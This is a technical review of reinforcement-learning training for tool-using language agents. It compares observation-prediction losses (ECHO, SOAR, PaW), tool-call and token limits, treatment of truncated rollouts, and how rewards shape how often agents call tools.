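| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO → ECHO | TBLite, GRPO → ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO → ECHO |
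|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% → 63.7% | 9.5% → 11.4% | 2.70% → 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5% → 73.1% | 11.6% → 12.9% | 7.64% → 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% → 65.0% | 9.8% → 15.1% | 5.17% → 10.79% |

The TerminalBench scores come from five attempts at each of 89 tasks. After expert demonstrations, the gain is one more success in 445 attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of a score at about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B both nearly double their scores, but the first model's 5.6-point gain is well above that error, while Qwen3-8B's 2.5-point gain could be chance. The evidence for the smaller models comes mainly from the held-out tasks, which resemble the training tasks.

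On those held-out tasks, ECHO without demonstrations did as well as GRPO with them (63.7% against 63.5%). On TerminalBench-2.0 it made up half the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a model how a terminal responds and what strategy to use on a task, and that prediction teaches only the first.

They also checked whether the models had learned to predict terminal output in general, by measuring each trained model's loss on the terminal output in 2,168 rollouts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. GRPO alone barely changed this loss. With ECHO, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on the held-out tasks, so its typical probability for the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. On TBLite, the loss fell only from 0.35 to 0.25. The model had therefore learned to better predict the output of another agent's commands, though much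 of what it learned was specific to the kind of task it trained on.

### Training with no reward at all

If prediction teaches a model useful things about terminals, it might help even without a reward. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the GRPO term and trained their best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The model still attempted tasks, but neither test results nor a loss on its own tokens affected the updates.

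The model's pass rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on tasks like those in its earlier training. On harder sets, the model often fell into loops of malformed calls, so the researchers kept only rollouts in which every call was valid. With that filter, the pass rate rose by 10.0 points on PyTerm, a set of tasks about writing Python scripts, and by 5.2 points on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

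These figures are the best change seen during each run, so they overstate the gains, and on TBLite even the best change was a loss. The starting model had also already trained on rewards for 500 steps, so the runs show that prediction can sometimes improve a competent policy, but not that it can create one. The model solved about 11% of tasks on both PyTerm and TBLite beforehand, so difficulty alone can't explain the different results. Shrivastava and colleagues think the results differ because the feedback does. A Python error usually points to the line that needs changing, while many TBLite tasks depend on configuration and running processes that the terminal doesn't show unless the model runs a command to check them.

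### Rewarding observations after confident actions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, reach a similar loss by another route. They leave the clipped objective as it is and give observation tokens a positive advantage in place of zero. For a token in the reply to action $k$, the advantage is

$$A=\lambda\,\sigma(-\tilde E_k),\qquad \tilde E_k=\frac{E_k-\mathrm{mean}(E)}{\mathrm{std}(E)},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

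where $E_k$ is the average entropy of the action's tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, so a confident action has low entropy. The mean and standard deviation cover the actions in the same rollout, because entropy differs between kinds of task.

With their setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, the reply to an action the model took with average confidence has an advantage of 0.10. The advantage is 0.15 if the model was one standard deviation more confident than average, and 0.05 if it was one standard deviation less confident. Their reasoning is that a half-trained agent takes many poor exploratory actions and learns more from the results of deliberate ones.

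A measurement on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model motivated the work of Li and colleagues. During ordinary GRPO training, the entropy of the model's actions fell while the entropy of its predictions for tool outputs rose. They interpret this as the model becoming more decisive without getting better at predicting the consequences of its actions. But the policy also changes its queries during training, so the later tool outputs are different text and may be harder to predict. The terminal experiment above avoided this problem by scoring every model on the same rollouts, and it found little change under GRPO.

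After a supervised warm-up, the models were trained to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and answer questions with a search engine. Over ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1 with SOAR and 57.7 with GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 55.2 with SOAR and 51.6 with GRPO. On harder web-search tasks, the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 37.4 to 41.2, and that of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 37.9 to 44.3.

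Most of these scores come from one attempt per question. About one point of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes from solving three more problems on the 2025 AIME. When Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and 4 to each search question, its ten scores averaged 54.6 with SOAR and 53.2 with GRPO, so the gain shrank from 3.4 points to 1.4. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain on web search shrank from 3.8 points to 2.0.

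They then removed parts of the method from the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 55.2 |
| Entropy not normalised within the rollout | 53.5 |
| Same advantage of 0.2 for every observation | 52.9 |
| No advantage for observations | 52.0 |

Giving every observation the same advantage of 0.2 kept less than a third of the gain, which suggests that the weighting by confidence matters more than the prediction itself. However, 0.2 is about twice the average advantage in the full method, so this version changed the strength of the signal as well as its distribution. A uniform 0.1 would have been a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues also describe the last version as standard GRPO, which scored 51.6 in their main results, so gaps of half a point mean little here.

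### Limiting the effect of unpredictable text

A third method, PaW, deals with text that no model could predict. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, the game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of the WebShop tokens that a trained model gave the lowest probabilities, 81% were surface details such as product codes, and 0.2% mattered to the task.

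Cross-entropy has the largest gradients on the tokens that the model gives the lowest probability, because the gradient on the logit of a token with probability $p$ has size $1-p$. PaW uses the loss $1-p$ instead, which gives a gradient of size $p(1-p)$. For a product code with a probability of 0.001, the gradient is 0.999 under cross-entropy and about 0.001 under PaW. PaW also leaves out tokens with a probability above 0.2, on the grounds that they are already learned well enough. Most of the training signal therefore comes from tokens with a low but not negligible probability.

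The weight on the prediction loss changes with success. For each group of attempts, it is

$$\lambda_g=1-\frac{\bar R_g}{R_{\max}}$$

where $\bar R_g$ is the group's average reward and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible. A group that always fails gets a weight of 1, and a group that always succeeds gets 0. PaW also trains only on the replies to the 75% of actions with the highest entropy, on the grounds that uncertain choices have the most informative consequences.

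This is the opposite of SOAR's rule, yet both papers report gains. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks and losses differ and PaW drops only a quarter of the replies. But they don't clearly show whether a developer should favour replies to confident actions or to uncertain ones.

On WebShop, PaW raised GRPO's success rate from 60.6% to 68.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 66.5% to 70.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over three training runs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. GRPO alone had almost no successes to learn from with this model, and predicting tool outputs gave it something to learn until successes appeared. On seven sets of search questions, the average score rose by only 0.9 points with both 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models.

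Lu and colleagues tested the parts of PaW on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Weight fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Cross-entropy in place of PaW's loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| Replies paired with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The cross-entropy run did worse than GRPO alone, but the weight on its cross-entropy loss could be as high as 1, which is 20 times the value that Shrivastava and colleagues used and five times the value at which their runs collapsed. The result shows that cross-entropy is harmful at that strength on these tasks, but not whether ECHO's approach would have helped with a weight of 0.05.

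### Whether better predictions cause the gains

Prediction training could help for reasons unrelated to learning about the environment. It adds many updates, which might make the model more orderly whatever the targets are. The run with mismatched replies in the table above was meant to check this, and it kept only a small part of the gain. The random-token run is a weaker check. A random token has a probability near zero, which PaW's loss barely raises, so the run was close to plain GRPO by design.

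Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, got a very different answer. They studied prediction as a separate stage of training, with no reward for completing tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model predicted its next observation in text and was rewarded according to how closely the prediction resembled the real observation. One control compared the prediction with an observation from a different point in the data, and another decided the reward by coin flip. They then tested the models on ALFWorld, with and without a list of permitted actions in the prompt.

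| Training | Correct predictions | Success with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on mismatched observations produced most of the gain but made predictions much worse. Without the list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three. All the trained models, even with a random reward, considered alternative actions more often and spent less time in loops.

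The two sets of controls probably disagree because their baselines differ. Che and colleagues compared their models with an untrained one that failed to execute a valid action on 63% of its turns, even with the list, so almost any training that made it more orderly would help. In the PaW experiments, every model also trained on task rewards, and GRPO had already taught the models to be more orderly. Any further gain from prediction depended on pairing actions with the correct replies. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run a control with mismatched output. They compared their main results with a GRPO baseline, but their reward-free gains only with the starting model, so some of the 10 points on PyTerm may not come from better predictions.

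*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication of ECHO, reports less favourable results. ECHO was unstable on search questions and WebShop, and some of its results were below those of plain reinforcement learning. The paper compares ECHO with its own proposed method, and neither task involves a terminal.

Their remedy is to choose which parts of an observation the model should predict. The software splits a search result into sentences and shows the model each one alone in place of the full result. It then measures the probability that the model assigns to the response it originally wrote. Sentences that score well above the average for that result become prediction targets, and if none do, the software skips that observation. If the model followed a misleading sentence, this method trains it to predict that sentence, because the score measures only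 how much the sentence influenced the response.

### Why masking and prediction can both help

Masking retrieved passages improved Search-R1's scores, yet ECHO, SOAR and PaW improve agents by training them on such text. These findings are compatible because removing the mask is quite different from adding a prediction loss.

A prediction loss always makes the tool's actual output more likely, and its gradient shrinks as the model's predictions improve. An unmasked policy gradient makes that output less likely after a failure, and can keep lowering its probability indefinitely.

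The weight on tool text also differs. In the successful perfume rollout, an unmasked loss gives the tool text five times the total weight of the model's own text. The tool text would have half the weight of the model's own text at SOAR's average advantage of 0.1, and about a twentieth in ECHO.

No single threshold fits all the results, because SOAR's value of one half is higher than the one fifth at which some ECHO runs collapsed. Clipping may explain part of this difference, because it applies to SOAR's observation tokens but not to ECHO's prediction loss.

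| | Small weight on tool text | Large weight on tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Sign follows the reward | Not tested in these papers | Search-R1 without the mask did worse |
| Always positive | ECHO and SOAR did better | ECHO at 0.2 could collapse, and PaW with cross-entropy did worse |

The existing results show that a large weight can do harm even when the sign is always positive. They don't show whether the sign matters, because the only experiment with a changing sign also used a large weight.

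A direct test would train one model on the same tasks in all four ways, plus a masked run, with the divisor for the model's own tokens held constant. If the run with a small weight whose sign follows the reward did about as well as the one with the small positive loss, the size of the weight alone would explain the difference in results. If it did no better than the masked run, the sign would matter too. The test should cover both a search engine and a terminal, because the masking result comes from encyclopedia passages and ECHO's gains come from command output, and the kind of text could be enough to explain the difference.

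Training on tool text may also encourage the model to invent tool outputs, a risk Verma warns of in supervised training. ECHO adds the same loss as supervised training, at a lower weight. The higher pass rates suggest that ECHO's models kept using the terminal, though Shrivastava and colleagues don't report how often the models invented output. The risk should be lower if the loss excludes the template text that opens a tool's reply.

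*ObsSpec* (2026) trains a second network to predict the observations, while the policy trains on rewards. The prediction loss therefore can't damage the policy, but the policy also can't benefit from what the second network learns.

### Which outputs are worth predicting

A tool's output is a useful target if it follows from the action and from what the model can already see. A Python error meets this condition well because it results from code the model wrote, and a model that could foresee the error might have avoided it. On four of five mathematics benchmarks, SOAR's 7-billion-parameter model made fewer failing Python calls than the one trained with GRPO. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, 5.4% of the SOAR model's calls failed, compared with 10.4% for the GRPO model.

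An encyclopedia passage is a poorer training target. In the perfume question, the model can predict that the search engine will return "McComb" only if it knows where Britney Spears was born. Training on the passage teaches the model a fact that the search engine already supplies, and does little to help it answer the next question. This fits PaW's small gains on search questions and the unstable results that Ran and colleagues got with ECHO.

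SOAR improved on search tasks, but another language model first condensed the search results into a summary relevant to the query. The text SOAR learned to predict was therefore shorter and contained less irrelevant material than raw web pages. The experiments don't include a run on the raw pages, so they don't show how much the summaries contributed.

Web shops and terminals return both predictable and arbitrary text. The model can learn that clicking on a product opens a page with a price and a buy button, but it can't learn to predict the product's code. When a command lists files, the model can predict the output if it created those files, but otherwise the output is arbitrary. Developers can remove some of the arbitrary text with rules, as ECHO does with warnings, or reduce its influence through the loss, as PaW does.

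These experiments trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. Even the best of them on TerminalBench-2.0 failed about eight in nine attempts. It is unclear how the gains change with model size. PaW's gain on WebShop shrank from 8.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 14 billion. ECHO's gain was larger at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion on TerminalBench-2.0, but smaller on the held-out tasks. A frontier model can probably already predict ordinary terminal output well, so the added loss would teach it less, except in unfamiliar software.

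## Limits on the number of tool calls

Without a limit, a model could keep searching until its context was full, whether or not tool outputs count in the loss. Training software therefore limits the calls, tokens or time each rollout can use.

A tool-call limit is a fixed maximum number of calls or turns. The number of calls differs from the number of turns when a model makes several calls in one turn, or uses a turn on a call that the software can't parse. A token limit caps the number of tokens in a rollout or a single turn, and a time limit caps how long the rollout may run. A rollout is truncated if any of these limits stops it before the model has finished.

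### Why training needs limits

In the simplest arrangement, the software generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them and then updates the model, so each step lasts as long as its slowest rollout. Suppose seven rollouts take 2 minutes each and an eighth takes 20. The average is 4.25 minutes, so the capacity reserved for the eight rollouts is used only 21% of the time. Real differences can be larger. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to search and browse the web, and found that the longest rollouts made dozens more calls than short ones and contained up to a hundred times as many tokens.

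Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, measured how much tool calls slow training when a model learns to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. An average training step took 118 seconds with no calls allowed, 237 seconds with one and 288 seconds with two. Some of this extra time depends on the infrastructure. *AgentMath* reports that running code on many machines in parallel cut the delay for a tool call from 175 seconds to 1.2.

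Calls also fill the context, so a token limit can end a rollout well before the call limit does. In *REDSearcher* (2026), which trains agents for long searches, rollouts often reach 128,000 tokens. Shrivastava and colleagues allowed 16 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each, but their context held only 16,000 tokens. The turns alone could total 32,768 tokens, even without the terminal's output, so an agent that writes long turns will run out of tokens before it runs out of turns. The same can happen in *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to inspect images with up to eight calls and 8,192 tokens. Both recipes leave only about 1,000 tokens per call.

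*FALCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, gives each rollout its own time limit so that a slow web page can't hold up the batch. But the time a rollout takes depends partly on how busy the servers are, so the same commands may finish in one rollout and time out in another, which adds noise to the reward.

### Limits in published recipes

Jin and colleagues give each Search-R1 rollout a budget $B$ of four actions. A malformed call uses up an action without retrieving anything.

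In the published algorithm, answering also counts as an action, so a budget of four allows three searches and an answer. The model that answered the perfume question used all three searches. A fourth search would have ended the rollout without an answer, for a reward of 0.

Other recipes allow far more:

| Work | Model size | Limits on one training rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | 1 call by default |
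| Jin and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | 4 actions |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 billion | 8 calls, 8,192 tokens |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion | 16 turns, 16,000 tokens, 10 minutes |
| Gao and colleagues, smaller models | 7 and 14 billion | 32 turns |
| Tao and colleagues | 4 and 30 billion | 60 calls |
| *AgentMath*, final stage | 1.7 to 30 billion | 96 calls, 96,000 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, largest model | 32 billion | 128 turns |

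The largest limit in the table is practical partly because Gao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model doesn't process the whole rollout at once. At each turn, the software gives it only the most recent 25,000 characters of its history, with the earlier reasoning reduced to summaries.

### What a limit teaches

Suppose a question needs six searches. A policy that makes all six would usually find the answer, while one that guesses after a single search is right 10% of the time. Under a limit of four calls, the six-search approach never earns a reward, so training never reinforces it. If a guess in the same group succeeds, GRPO also makes the attempts that were cut off less likely.

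A tight limit can also discourage tool use altogether. Hu and colleagues derive an idealised equation for training on final answers alone. Let $I$ be the share of rollouts that use a tool, $C$ the success rate of those rollouts and $D$ the success rate of the rest. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

Training increases tool use when $C$, the success rate of rollouts with tools, is above $D$, the success rate of rollouts without them, and reduces it when $C$ is below $D$. For example, if rollouts would succeed 60% of the time with tools and 40% without them, training increases tool use. A limit on tool calls that cuts off half of the successes with tools lowers $C$ to 30%, so training reduces tool use instead.

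In their experiment, tool use declined this way in one model that had first learned from demonstrations with four or more calls each. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 43.5% of test questions correctly with tools available and 63.5% without them. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of test rollouts that used a tool from 50.6% to 5.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to demonstrations that contained little reasoning before each call. The limit may also have contributed, because the tool-using rollouts averaged 5.6 calls before reinforcement learning. But every run had the same limit, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the demonstrations.

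In *ToRL*, raising the limit from one tool call to two increased a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by about 2 percentage points and lengthened each training step by 22%. Li and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but two of the benchmarks are the 30-problem AIME contests, where three more correct answers in total would be enough to produce it.

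Gao and colleagues make the strongest case for high limits, arguing that limits of ten turns or fewer keep agents from learning complex search strategies. They illustrate this with a question that has four unknowns. A 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model couldn't break the question into parts, made vague queries and drew conclusions that its search results didn't support. Their own agent, trained from the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a limit of 128 turns, solved it, then used more turns to check its conclusions.

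Reinforcement learning raised this agent's score by 15.0 points to 58.7 on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and by 22.4 points to 51.1 on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of hard search questions. The Search-R1 model scored 28.6 and 19.5 with the same tools. But the two agents also differ in starting model, training questions and reward, and Gao and colleagues report no run of their own agent under a shorter limit. Their results show that training with a long limit can work well, but not how much of the gain comes from the limit.

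It is also unclear how much of the limit the agent used, though both reported maximums are well above ten calls. The paper's summary says the longest training rollouts had over 100 calls and 400,000 tokens, but its account of training gives a maximum of around 40 calls, with peaks of 70, and a little over 150,000 tokens.

The smaller models in the same work needed far fewer tool calls. They had a limit of 32 turns, but the number of searches rose only to about six. That is still more than Search-R1 allows, and the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 58.0 on seven question sets, compared with 54.3 for Search-R1. For questions like these, a limit of eight or ten turns might have worked about as well as 32.

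### What to do with truncated rollouts

A truncated search rollout has no answer to check. The software can score the rollout 0, as Search-R1 does, leave its tokens out of the loss, or make the model answer with the information it has. In *ToRL*, the software ignores any code the model writes after reaching the tool-call limit, so the model has to finish in text.

In an example group of eight rollouts, three are correct, three are wrong and two are truncated. If the truncated ones score 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The table gives the resulting advantages under GRPO. The last row is for the case where one of the two forced answers is right.

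| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Left out of the loss, but counted as 0 in the group's mean and deviation | +1.29 | −0.77 | No update |
| Removed from the group | +1 | −1 | No update |
| Forced to answer | +1 | −1 | +1 and −1 |

The effect on the policy is easier to see by separating two quantities. Let $P$ be the chance that a rollout finishes and $m$ the success rate among those that do, so the overall success rate is $Pm$. If truncated rollouts score 0, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the average update follows

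$$\nabla(Pm) = P\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla P$$

The first term improves the answers and the second encourages the policy to finish. If the software leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss and uses a baseline $b$ for the rest, the average update becomes

$$P\,\nabla m + (m-b)\,\nabla P$$

In the example, $P$ is 0.75 and $m$ is 0.5. Scoring truncated rollouts 0 gives finishing a weight of 0.5. Leaving them out of the loss but counting them in the mean makes $b$ 0.375, so the weight falls to 0.125. Removing them from the group raises $b$ to 0.5, so the weight falls to 0.

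With a weight of 0, training doesn't discourage the policy from running out of calls. Because a wrong answer gets a negative advantage and an unfinished rollout gets none, the policy does better to keep searching than to give an uncertain answer. In an extreme case, a policy that finishes 10% of its rollouts and gets 90% of those right has an excellent $m$ but solves only 9% of its tasks.

Giving truncated rollouts a reward of 0 penalises sound work that needed more tool calls. Forcing the model to answer at the limit gives that work a chance to earn a reward and teaches the model to answer from incomplete evidence, but it gives the model no incentive to stop early.

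### Evidence on filtering

Most of the evidence comes from models that write a single long response without tools. *DAPO* (2025) explains that the usual penalty for truncated responses adds noise, because a sound response may be penalized only for its length. It introduces "overlong filtering", which masks the loss of truncated responses, and a softer alternative that keeps them in the loss but subtracts a penalty that grows with length over a set interval.

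Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the idea to an agent that fixes software issues, trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone. Its version, named "compact filtering" in the *DeepSWE Preview* model card, masks the loss of any rollout that reaches the maximum context, the step limit or 20 minutes of generation.

A coding agent's files can be tested even if its rollout was truncated, so the training software could reward truncated rollouts that pass the tests. Masking them gives up that signal, but it also avoids reinforcing agents that fix the bug and then fail to stop. The agent trained with this masking solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. The model card lists the masking among several changes to GRPO, so this score is only weak evidence of the masking's effect.

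Later work found that filtering helps less as the token limit rises. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model on mathematics in four stages with rising token limits, and compared filtering out truncated responses with giving them a negative reward. Filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens and less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did worse than the penalty at 32,000. This pattern makes sense if short limits mostly cut off sound reasoning, whereas long ones mostly cut off rambling. In the last stage, the model trained with the penalty wrote shorter responses and still did better, particularly on code.

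*VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either of *DAPO*'s remedies when training a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle. Filtering produced the longest responses of the methods compared. The soft penalty produced the shortest, and *VL Norm* suggests that this limited exploration.

*EasyPPO* (2026), which studied filtering under PPO, reports the clearest failure. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding truncated rollouts from the training of both the policy and the value network raised the reward among finished rollouts, but the share of truncated rollouts approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. The formula above predicts this result when finishing has a weight of 0.

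The proposed remedy leaves truncated rollouts out of the policy's update but keeps them in the value network's training. The value network learns to predict a low reward when a rollout seems likely to be truncated. Rollouts that finish tend to earn more than predicted, so training encourages finishing. Under GRPO, including truncated rollouts in the group's mean reward while masking their loss has a similar effect.

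These results favour filtering out truncated rollouts when the limit is tight and sound work often exceeds it, and penalising them when the limit is generous. When filtering, it helps to track the share of rollouts that are truncated, because the reward among finished ones can rise while the agent gets worse.

### Limits that grow and rollouts that resume

A developer can start with a low limit to avoid wasting time early in training, then raise it so that it doesn't cut off good work later. *AgentMath* starts with limits of 48 calls and 48,000 tokens, then raises them to 72 calls and 72,000 tokens, and finally to 96 calls and 96,000 tokens. Each increase comes when the limit truncates more than 10% of rollouts. In the run the paper describes, the token limit rose at steps 120 and 280, and the call limit at steps 140 and 320.

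Over that run, the average number of calls per problem rose from 27 to 31 and the average length from 24,000 tokens to 30,000. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 89.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 72.2% to 84.7% on the 2025 contest. The averages stayed well below even the first limit, so raising the limits must have mattered mainly for the hardest problems. The larger limits account for an unknown part of the accuracy gains, which include everything the model learned during reinforcement learning. The number of calls may also have risen because the reward includes a bonus for correct answers that grows with each call.

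Gao and colleagues kept the limit at 128 turns and made the training questions harder instead. The first training stage mixed easy and hard questions, and the second kept only those that needed at least five calls. The second stage raised the score from 52.8 to 58.7 on GAIA and from 42.1 to 51.1 on xBench-DeepSearch. A higher limit helps little if the training questions can be answered in two or three calls.

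With high limits, slow rollouts can again hold up the batch. *AgentMath* deals with this through partial rollouts. Each training iteration advances a rollout by at most 24 calls and 24,000 tokens. An unfinished rollout goes into a pool and resumes in a later iteration. A rollout of 60 calls would take three iterations, of 24, 24 and 12 calls. The rollout keeps its context when it pauses and receives its reward when it ends. Only the overall limit of 96 calls or 96,000 tokens can truncate it.

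*AgentMath* reports that partial rollouts made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast, and that all its changes to the system together made it four to five times as fast. Resuming rollouts has drawbacks. The server has to hold or reprocess a long context, and GRPO can't compute advantages until every rollout in the group has a reward. The model also changes between segments, so different versions generate different parts of the same rollout. The software therefore has to store the probabilities from each segment to compute the ratios used in the update.

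Gao and colleagues' system generates rollouts continuously instead of pausing them at fixed points. It starts an update as soon as enough rollouts have finished, without waiting for the slowest. A long rollout can still span several versions of the model, so the same concern about stored probabilities applies.

### When the limit changes after training

An agent trained under one limit may later be run under a different one. If the new limit is lower, an agent used to long searches may run out of calls before it answers. If the new limit is higher, the agent may not use the extra calls, because training never rewarded it for using more calls than the old limit allowed.

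Some evidence suggests that agents can benefit from more turns. Gao and colleagues made their trained 32-billion-parameter agent take a minimum number of turns, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose as they increased the minimum. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) varied the maximum number of turns for an agent that navigates code repositories, and found that a higher maximum generally improved results both before and after reinforcement learning. Since the untrained model improved too, part of the benefit doesn't require training with the higher limit.

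Shrivastava and colleagues trained with 16,000 tokens of context but tested on TerminalBench-2.0 with 32,000 tokens and different agent software. GRPO still improved on the starting model, from 4.3% to 5.2% at 14 billion parameters and from 1.6% to 2.7% at 8 billion. These gains are small, and because both the context and the software changed, it is unclear how much the longer context helped. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same limits in training and testing.

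### Telling the model how many calls remain

The Search-R1 prompt includes the words "You can search as many times as you want", but the loop stops the model after four actions. The model can learn about the limit only by reaching it. Because the limit is always four and the model can see its earlier searches, it could learn to answer in time, but it couldn't tell from its context if the limit had changed.

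Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested whether telling agents their tool-call limit helps. They used 2025 models without further training. The agents could search the web and open pages, with a separate budget for each tool. A component called Budget Tracker first gives the agent brief advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels. After each tool reply, it adds the number of calls used and remaining.

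The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. The budget applies to each tool separately.

| Agent | Budget | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
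| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

With a budget of 100, the standard agent made only about 14 searches. It usually stopped because it judged that it had a good enough answer or was stuck, so raising the limit would have changed little. The agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 did as well as the standard agent with 100, at 31% lower cost. Compared with the standard agent at a budget of 10, it scored 2.5 points higher and cost 31% more, partly because it opened nearly twice as many pages.

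The tracker also improved accuracy when the budget was 100. Averaged over three runs, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points across all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Several of these gains are close to the variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all nine. The tracker also supplies advice and a reminder to make good use of the available resources, so some of the benefit may come from those instructions rather than from the count of remaining calls.

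These experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn if it saw its remaining budget throughout reinforcement learning. Showing the number of calls left would probably matter most when the limit varies, as it does in *AgentMath* or when an agent moves from training to use. A policy that sees different limits in training can learn to search broadly when many calls remain and to answer when only one does. If it was trained under a single hidden limit, it can't distinguish these situations once the limit changes. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning When Not to Act* that hard limits restrict tool use on difficult questions as much as on easy ones.

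## Overuse of tools and rewards that charge for each call

A tool-call limit has no effect on an agent that stays below it, and an outcome-only reward does not favor making fewer calls. The number of calls can therefore rise or fall during training without the designer intending it.

### Why tool use rises or falls

GRPO makes a call more likely when the rollouts that contain it score above the group's average, and less likely when they score below it. Let $I$ again be the share of rollouts that use a tool, $C$ their success rate and $D$ the success rate of the rest. The group's average is $IC+(1-I)D$, so the rollouts with tools exceed it by

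$$C-\big[IC+(1-I)D\big]=(1-I)(C-D)$$

Multiplying this push by $I$, the share of rollouts that receive it, gives $I(1-I)(C-D)$, the change in tool use that Hu and colleagues derived.

The comparison depends on how well the model uses the tool at that point in training, so the model can stop calling a useful tool because it uses it badly. If $C$ equals $D$, the reward neither encourages nor discourages calls, so a habit of pointless calls can persist.

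With the Search-R1 recipe, searching usually increases the reward, and a base model searches more as training proceeds. In their study of format and retrieval rewards, Jin and colleagues also tested how the number of searches depends on the search engine. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model using PPO with four engines over the same copy of Wikipedia. One returned random passages, and another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, a neural network that turns queries and passages into vectors, and returned the closest passages, one using an exact comparison and the other a faster approximate one.

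| Engine | Retrieval recall | Average exact match | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Gradually rose |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Stayed moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Stayed moderate |

Random passages never help and can distract the model, so $C$ is no higher than $D$ and training discourages searching. The final score of 0.241 is below the 0.276 that the same base model reached without search in Search-R1's comparison run, so the random engine may have done some harm before the model stopped using it. With BM25, one query often misses the answer and a reworded one may find it, so rollouts with more searches succeed more often. A rising number of searches can therefore indicate either a poor engine or a better agent.

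Which search engine is weaker also depends on the questions. BM25 scored higher than approximate E5 on HotpotQA (0.404 against 0.372) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.370 against 0.287), two datasets whose questions need several searches.

Jin and colleagues then switched the agents' search engines after training. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 0.280 using BM25 and 0.496 using Google, while the agent trained with exact E5 scored 0.560 using Google. The better engine helped both agents, but this comparison measured only accuracy. An agent that learned to search repeatedly because its engine was poor might keep doing so with a good one, wasting money on the extra searches.

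### Image tools under an outcome reward

The decline in tool use described in the previous section occurred in one of three runs in an experiment by Hu and colleagues. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python. They prepared three sets of 2,000 demonstrations of similar total length. Each set had 1,500 demonstrations with tool calls and the same 500 without. The demonstrations with tool calls made one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third.

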